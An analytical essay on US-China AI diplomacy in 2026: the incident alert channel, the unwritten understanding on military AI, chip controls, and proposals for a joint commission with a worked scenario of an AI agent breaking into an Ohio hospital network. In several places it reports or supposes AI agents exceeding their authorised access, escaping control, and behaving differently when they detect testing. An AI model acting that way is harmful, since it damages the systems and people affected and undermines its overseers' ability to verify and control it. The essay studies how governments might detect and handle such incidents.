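American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. That November in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to agree on because neither government had to reveal anything or admit inspectors, but it also meant that nobody could check whether they complied.

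The United States and China returned to the subject of AI under Trump. In *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, Mueller (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that officials in September picked up where they had "left off in Beijing", where Trump and Xi had met in May. On 20 September Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to a Chinese delegation in Manhattan. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the discussion did not cover American export controls on chips and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" and described them as part of the two countries' trade consultations.

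Trump and Xi then met in Washington but ended their summit without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted on the final day in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of*. The two governments instead published separate statements of what the leaders had agreed. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares them. The Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House gave much the same account but added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term the Chinese ministry did not use.

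The statements commit both governments to talk. They do not define an incident or mention limits, inspections or a penalty for staying silent after one. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, also wanted to know "who sits at each end" of the channel.

### Who leads the talks

Bessent leads the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side. Both men run their countries' trade negotiations, and officials have prepared the AI talks within that framework, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from UDN.

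This arrangement is practical because the two men already meet often and have direct access to their presidents, which the scientists at the 1958 Conference of Experts badly lacked. But a finance minister is an unusual contact for an incident such as a hacked power station. The arrangement also makes it easy for either side to use AI safety as a bargaining chip, for instance by refusing to attend a session until the other lowers a tariff. Russia's cancellation of the New START meeting in Cairo showed how quickly an unrelated dispute can stop a commission from meeting.

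The two armed forces have separate, more experienced groups. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for their Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group. Another group, on avoiding dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft, met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The armed forces are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreements within the US administration have slowed it. If an AI agent attacked a military network, officers in these groups might be quicker to reach than anyone in the trade delegations.

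### The incident channel in practice

By mid-November the incident channel was still not working. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the two governments had so far relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent said the two sides would use that month's meetings in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other.

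Suppose that on a Saturday night an AI agent built by an American company breaks into the computers of a Chinese power network. The company notices on Sunday and tells the government, though no federal law requires it to. An American official has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to mention to Beijing, with no agreed definition of "serious," and find someone to make the phone call. Bessent reaches He Lifeng, who has to find out which Chinese agency knows about the network. By then Chinese engineers may have seen the intrusion and concluded that the NSA was responsible.

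Bessent would say it was an accident, but he might have to hand over the agent's logs to be believed, and the company would own those logs. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called a hotline "a step in the right direction" for such cases. These cases are plausible because OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

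A channel would still be useful here because it would save hours, and an early call is more credible than an explanation given after the victim complains. If a company later published its logs and they matched what Bessent had said, his next warning would be more believable. But all this depends on the company reporting the incident at the start, which is why the consultant Paul Triolo put domestic reporting rules first.

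### Shenzhen and military AI

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The main result on AI was an understanding about human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent reported the next day. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

Neither government put this in writing after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua's vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

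The 2024 statement covered a single decision, whether to use a nuclear weapon, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. The new understanding covers far more decisions but is known only from Bessent's description. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could comply by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. If approving the operation is enough, a person could authorise a swarm of drones in the morning and let the software choose targets all day. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

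Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could rely on whatever an AI system recommends. Humans would still be involved in every decision, but AI would effectively make it. The American and Chinese militaries also have incentives to automate more. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Liao says China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents.

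Trump told reporters that he and Xi had also agreed on "joint guardrails". After the summit he said both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Trump did not say what the rules would be, which leaves negotiators little to draft from, but he ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He had also told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence. He may simply mean that he prefers a bargain with Xi to rules made by the United Nations.

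### Did the November session take place?

The White House had said the new dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments had announced the dialogue in September, but *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented a speech Bessent gave on 10 November as the launch. UDN then reported that the governments had confirmed a session for the 27th and that their teams were settling the agenda and the list of participants. On 24 November, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month.

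By early December, nobody seems to have publicly confirmed that the session had taken place. Only the one report gave a date. It also said the two sides had promised a new round in the fourth quarter, which would give them until the end of December, but the official statements had said November.

Officials may have postponed the session or decided that the talks in Shenzhen counted as the November exchange. They could also have met in secret, but that seems less likely because both governments had announced the dialogue as an achievement and would have wanted credit for holding it. The military working groups met that month, and newspapers could report the dates and cities.

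The Chinese embassy's account of its plans also leaves unclear which closed bodies deal with AI security. On 3 December the diplomat Qiu Wenxing told a Washington audience that he wanted 2027 to be a "year of implementation" for relations between the two countries. He listed four priorities: meetings between the leaders, cooperation on trade and law enforcement, Taiwan, and global governance, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触* (2026). AI could come under two of these, but he did not list it separately.

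Trump is due to host the G20 summit in Doral, Florida, on 14 and 15 December, and he is expected to meet Xi there for the fourth time since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. The two presidents could announce a working channel or a new date for the dialogue. If they do neither, the September agreement will have produced little in its first three months beyond preparatory meetings and an unwritten understanding about the military.

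Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought Trump was willing to allow talks because Trump believed the United States was ahead. On that reasoning, American interest in talks could fade if Chinese models caught up, which is when a limit might be worth more to both sides.

### Chips outside the talks

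In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power without buying the hardware, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, which cites Reuters. The H200 is still the best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips. He also played down reports that he and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disagreed about how strict the controls should be.

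Lianhe Zaobao reports that members of Congress are trying to add measures to December's defence bill that would restrict chip exports further, close the remaining route through rented computing, and require exported chips to report their location.

Scher and Thiergart proposed location tracking as one way to verify an agreement between rivals. If Congress imposes it on Chinese buyers first, they will see it as a tool for enforcing an American embargo. Beijing might then reject it in a treaty, even if American chips were tracked too. But engineers would learn whether the technology works and how people try to defeat it, which would help any future inspector.

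The United States is also building a group of supplier states. On 15 November the State Department announced that nine members of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that began in December 2025, had signed a declaration with the United States on protecting AI supply chains. The nine include Britain, Japan, South Korea and India. The signatories promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to VOA. The nuclear suppliers faced a similar complaint in the 1970s, but their group included the Soviet Union. Pax Silica is more like CoCom because it excludes China, the rival whose behaviour matters most.

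Keeping chips out of the dialogue probably helped start it, since neither government had to compromise on its most valuable technology. But it also removes the one concession that Washington could offer in return for a serious Chinese commitment. The American negotiators can offer warnings and advice on testing, which are unlikely to persuade China to accept a limit on training.

### What each body can do

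| Body | Exchange information | Negotiate with other states | Verify | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing framework under the executive order | Between developers and US agencies | No | Classified tests of models that developers submit | No, developers take part voluntarily |
| White House Accord | No duty to inform regulators | No | Outside auditors | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Working out how companies should report incidents | Not its main task | No inspection powers | No, it is not a regulator |
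| CAISSI | Test results | No | Its own tests, on a small budget | No |
| US-China dialogue | Risks and testing methods | Possible, but no written limits so far | No | No |
| US-China incident channel | Warnings, once it works | No | No | No |
| Pax Silica | Among the partners | Joint declarations | Through each member | Through each member |
| US chip controls | No | Kept out of September's AI talks | Licences, and perhaps location tracking | Yes, against sellers |

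The chip controls are the strongest power in the table, but China never agreed to them. Everything the two governments have set up together is in the first two columns. The two are roughly where the United States and the Soviet Union were in the late 1950s, when they could discuss a test ban but had no system for monitoring one.

The American tests could help fill the gap, but their secrecy makes this difficult. If Washington told Beijing that a new model was safe to release, Chinese officials could not see the questions, the threshold or the model's score. A second set of tests, written for sharing, would have to leave out the most dangerous questions.

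## How could a joint commission on AI be set up?

Proposals for a joint body on AI range from a regular meeting of technical officials to an authority that could stop a company from training a model.

### From technical talks to an international agency

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings commentary, proposes that technical officials from both governments compare how they test models and reduce risks. They would start with models that help people hack or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and with model errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. Other forums would deal with export controls and Chinese access to American models.

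This should work for measures that each country would take anyway. For example, an American company would want to fix a flaw that lets its AI agents escape, whatever Chinese companies do. But a country that limited training on its own could fall behind, so a training limit would probably require a bargain.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five results for that September's talks: an "AI red phone", a definition of a "genuine security threat", a regular working group, a joint commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control, and a statement by the two presidents. The Center, a Washington think tank, wanted the working group to discuss slowing AI development, though it did not expect a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander, by contrast, would leave any restrictions until the two sides trust each other more.

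Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies an obstacle inside each government, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". The officials who know how to test a model usually have no authority to give orders, which often rests with people who lack that knowledge. The roadmap predicts that one or two years of work will produce a mix of expert channels, political oversight and a few narrow confidence-building measures.

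In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from Sandia, the American weapons laboratory, Camp and Bachman (2025) suggested official talks on military AI, a leaders' summit and unofficial meetings with more scientists and engineers. They also suggested that Washington could work with Britain and Japan instead if relations with China became too poor. Leaders' summits have since taken place. Unofficial meetings could still help a commission, because experts can use them to try out an inspection method without committing their governments to it.

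Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research and share the benefits of AI while checking that countries regulate their most advanced developers. It would grow out of the existing network of government testing institutes and eventually audit data centres. Countries that failed its checks could not import advanced chips. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. The plan would be difficult to start because the testing network does not include China, and the threat to withhold chips will weaken if China learns to make its own.

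### The draft superintelligence treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. They drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building such AI, though they admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign one.

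The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Several well-known models of 2025 used more than that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Owners would have to use a monitored facility to house any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

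An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and test models. Either council member could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The two countries would also run separate verification efforts with their own intelligence services. The technical body would have to protect commercial and state secrets, yet give Washington and Beijing all the information it received. It would keep an American company's training code from journalists, but Chinese inspectors would have to check the code before approving a run. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that a government might reject the whole treaty to avoid exposing such secrets to the other side.

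The rule on challenge inspections has a more obvious weakness: the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the council had agreed by consensus. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

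### Mandate and members

Governments could quickly set up a commission that only exchanges information, and nobody would have to admit fault, but it could not settle a dispute. A commission that supervises limits could do more, but the two governments have not agreed on any limits. A mandate to handle cross-border incidents would be a reasonable compromise, because it would give the members real cases to work on. The mandate should also cover ambiguous situations, as the Standing Consultative Commission's did, since at first nobody may know whether an AI agent escaped or someone sent it.

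Each delegation needs someone who can make decisions and someone who understands the models. MacCarthy and Schonander think the 2024 talks in Geneva went badly because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The Asia Society, however, describes the American team as generalists too. In both accounts, at least one delegation lacked people who could examine a model.

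The American testing centre, CAISI, has the expertise but no power over developers. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The National Security Agency knows more about hacking, but its presence could make every question look like spying. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is a network of institutes that has no official authority, though some of the institutes test models.

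A senior official and four or five specialists from each side might be enough for a joint commission, if the specialists stay for several years. Keeping them that long may be difficult in Washington. The Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic.

AI companies could be full members, give evidence as witnesses or stay out. The Center for American Progress proposes a working group that would include companies and independent safety groups, as appropriate. Company engineers know the most about their own models, but as members they would learn about their competitors' weaknesses and help judge their own products. It would be safer to call them as witnesses and have them leave before the members discuss the findings. Safety groups could help design the commission's tests without seeing confidential cases.

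### Permission to share secrets

Delegates can share only what their own laws allow. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. An American engineer might therefore need a licence to explain to a Chinese delegate how such a model works. China's Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

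Governments could approve each disclosure separately. This would give them the most control, but it could delay a warning during the hours when it is most valuable. They could instead agree in advance on a short list of facts that duty officers may always send, such as the time of an incident and the internet addresses involved. Officers might then occasionally release something a government would rather have kept secret. The commission could start work before there is a full agreement on exchanging classified information, which the warhead experts had to wait for in the 1990s.

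The members also have to decide who can see which evidence. If every delegate sees everything, neither side can easily claim that the other misled it, but one careless delegate can leak all of it. The commission could give all members a summary, let two named experts from each side read the logs in a guarded room, and give nobody the model weights. The experts would then have to persuade colleagues who had not seen the logs.

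Intelligence services often share information on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission. A commission could adopt this rule to encourage disclosure. But a government could use it to hide an embarrassing failure, so the rule should not cover the fact that an incident took place.

### Evidence and deadlock

If a commission accepted only jointly collected evidence, its findings would be hard to dispute, but it might have no evidence for weeks. Intelligence reports arrive sooner, but the accused party cannot check their sources. The members could use such reports to open a case but not to decide it.

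They should also answer three questions separately: which AI system did the damage, who was running it, and whether anyone intended the result. The evidence may be strong for the first and almost worthless for the last, and a single verdict of "responsible" would hide that difference.

Requiring consensus keeps both governments involved, but it also lets the accused government block a finding. A neutral chair with a casting vote could break the deadlock, though neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to obey a ruling it considers dangerous. The commission could require consensus for its findings but let certain steps go ahead unless both governments object. These steps might include preserving logs, convening the experts and publishing each side's statement. A government could still reject the conclusion, but it could not stop an investigation from starting by objecting alone.

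### Records, legislatures and expiry

A word-for-word record helps when governments later disagree about what they promised, but delegates may speak less freely if they know one exists. Short minutes, signed in both languages, would mostly avoid this problem. They would also avoid a repeat of what happened with November's understanding on military AI, which outsiders know only from Bessent's account.

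The commission should have the right to publish its own notices. In June 2026 US officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its model evaluations. If a joint body relied on a national agency to publish its notices, that agency's government could pause those too.

The US and Chinese presidents could create a commission by themselves in weeks, but their successors could drop it just as quickly. The channel opened in Geneva in 2024 ended with the change of administration in Washington. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it, which could take years. The presidents could set up the commission first and then, within a year, ask their legislatures for a budget and a law on company reporting. Congress might refuse or attach conditions that Beijing would reject. China's legislature is unlikely to challenge its leaders, so legislative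 review would mainly restrain the Americans.

A fixed end date forces governments to review the arrangement, but it can end a useful body during a quarrel, as happened with New START's commission. Scher and colleagues propose a permanent treaty, with a review every three years and a year's notice for withdrawal.

The thresholds in an agreement may need to change much sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if training a model took 10²⁴ operations, training an equally able one three years later would take 10²⁴/3³, or about 4 × 10²². The commission could therefore be permanent while its thresholds expire every year. To avoid a gap, an old threshold could stay in force for another 60 days while the members negotiate a new one.

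### When should a government raise the alarm?

The Center for American Progress took the phrase "genuine security threat" from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted to distinguish such threats from "merely technological competition". The Center suggests starting with a narrow definition of the phrase and widening it over time.

A definition based on harm, such as a death or a week without electricity, would be clear, but the warning would come too late. Counting any unauthorised access would give early warnings, but possibly so many that officials stopped reading them.

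A better rule would require a government to give notice if an agent had entered a network that runs a hospital, power grid, water supply or payment system in the other country. It would also require notice if an agent had entered any foreign network and the agent's operator could not confirm that the agent had stopped.

The rule must also say how certain an official has to be. Suppose that an early warning of a real incident is worth 50 times as much as a false alarm costs. If p is the probability that the incident is real, a warning is worthwhile when

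50p > 1 − p

This is true when p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If false alarms do five times as much harm, perhaps because they make later warnings less believable, the threshold rises to about 9%. In both cases, an official who waited for proof would wait far too long.

### A break-in at a hospital

Suppose a Chinese company called Lantern uses an AI agent to look for flaws in its own software. The agent finds a password on a supplier's server and uses it to enter the network of a hospital group in Ohio. It takes no patient files, but its scanning overloads the appointment system.

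A Lantern engineer notices the unusual traffic and must tell the Chinese duty officer at once. Because the agent has entered a hospital network, the duty officer must warn the American duty officer, even though nobody has been hurt. The hospital reports separately to the American authorities. If the hospital had noticed the break-in first, the American duty officer would have started the process by asking Beijing for help.

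The deadlines below are illustrative and run from the moment the engineer becomes suspicious.

| Deadline | China sends | The United States sends | Both withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The time, the kind of network, the agent's internet addresses, and whether it has stopped | Confirmation of receipt, and whether patients are in danger | Anything not needed to stop the agent |
| 24 hours | A list of outside systems the agent reached, how it got in, and fingerprints of the model and its logs | The effects on the hospital, and fingerprints of its network logs | Model weights, training methods and patient records |
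| 72 hours | The agent's instructions and permissions, log extracts, and a first explanation | Matching extracts from the hospital's logs, and questions | Unrelated logs and intelligence sources |

The first message should state that sending it is not an admission of fault, or lawyers may spend the hour arguing about its wording. The files' fingerprints (hashes) would reveal any later changes to them.

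The draft superintelligence treaty would give a government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain, half the ten days allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention. That might suit a dispute over a suspicious data centre, but it is too long when a hospital is under attack. Scher and colleagues accept that five days may be too long.

After 72 hours, two experts from each country examine the cause. They read the relevant logs in a guarded room at Lantern's data centre. The American experts bring a copy of the hospital's network with invented patients, and Lantern runs the agent inside it on its own computers. A device that both sides trust confirms that the model has the right fingerprint. The Americans can watch what the agent does without receiving the weights, though they will learn something about its abilities.

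Suppose the experts give the agent its original instructions 100 times and it breaks into the copy 12 times. Lantern's claim that the original break-in was an accident then looks plausible. If the agent never breaks in, the claim may still be true, because Lantern might have run the agent 10,000 times that month. A fault that occurs three times in 10,000 runs has only about a 3% chance of appearing in 100. The agent may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

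Once the hospital has closed the gap, the commission publishes a short notice. It gives the date, the kind of network, the effect on patients, the likely cause and how confident the experts are. It also covers what Lantern changed and any disagreement. The notice leaves out the password, the log extracts and any flaw that other hospitals have not yet repaired.

### Denial, missing logs and a leak

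Suppose Beijing denies that Lantern ran the agent. The denial might be true, because most Chinese models are open source and anyone could have downloaded this one. The model's fingerprint would not show who ran the agent, since every unaltered copy has the same one. The experts would need other evidence, such as traffic records from the data centre.

The rule for handling deadlock matters most here. If every step requires consensus, Beijing can block the case on the first day. If the experts meet unless both sides object, the Americans can at least present their network records and ask for the matching Chinese ones. Beijing could also help shut the agent down without accepting responsibility, which would matter more to the hospital than a verdict.

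In another version, Beijing cooperates but Lantern refuses to hand over its logs, saying they contain trade secrets. The guarded room might reassure an honest company. If Lantern still refuses, someone needs the legal power to compel it, and the commission has none. Each country would have to create that power in its own law before an incident. Washington would have more to change, since it does not even require developers to report incidents.

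Companies could also be required to store an encrypted copy of their agents' logs with an independent auditor, who would release it only on a government order. This would stop a company from deleting evidence, although the store would be an attractive target for spies. If the logs are never handed over, the commission should record that evidence is missing, because saying it had "found no evidence" of wrongdoing would reward the refusal to share them.

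In the last version, someone leaks the hospital's name and the method of entry to a newspaper thirty hours after the break-in. Criminals try the same method on other hospitals that use the same supplier. How much damage follows depends on the rules about who could see the details. If only the hospital, the supplier and a few experts had them, investigators have a short list of suspects, and the newspaper probably has less to print.

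The commission's publication rules also matter because news of an incident could leak. With a prepared statement, the commission could confirm within an hour or two that an incident took place, that the agent has stopped and that the two governments are working together. If it has to negotiate the wording first, the leaker's account will be the only one available until it finishes. Beijing might also delay its next warning, expecting it to end up in the press.

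### Could a weak commission make things worse?

A commission that cannot inspect or compel anything could still make people feel safer. A senator who hears that the two countries have a channel may see less reason to vote for a reporting law, and a company may point to the talks when it opposes one. The Asia Society warns that endorsement by leaders without institutions behind it produces "a channel, not a process". Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder as more AI chips spread around the world, so delay is also a risk.

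The usual argument is that rivals must begin with small steps. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments must rebuild a minimum of trust before they can discuss red lines. Scher and colleagues want a far stronger agreement, but they also outline a modest start, as part of one possible path rather than a recommendation. The two countries would first issue a joint declaration and open secure channels. They would then exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs.

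Modest channels have a mixed record of building capacity. The seismologists' joint trials gave test-ban negotiators a working system, but the AI delegates who met in Geneva in 2024 only talked and produced little. Such channels are therefore more likely to build capacity if their members practise the work they may one day have to do.

A joint commission could test its alert channel with two unannounced drills a year and publish how long each side took to answer. If a duty officer took nine hours to answer an alert that required a reply within one, legislators would know that the channel did not work. The founding text could also state that the commission does not inspect or certify any model, which would make it harder for a company to use the talks as proof that its models are safe.

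The two sides could use a real case for their first exercise. The Center for American Progress wanted Washington to open the September talks with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to let the Chinese delegates ask questions. Both delegations could then work out what they would have sent by the one-hour, 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, and which facts their own laws would have stopped them from sending.
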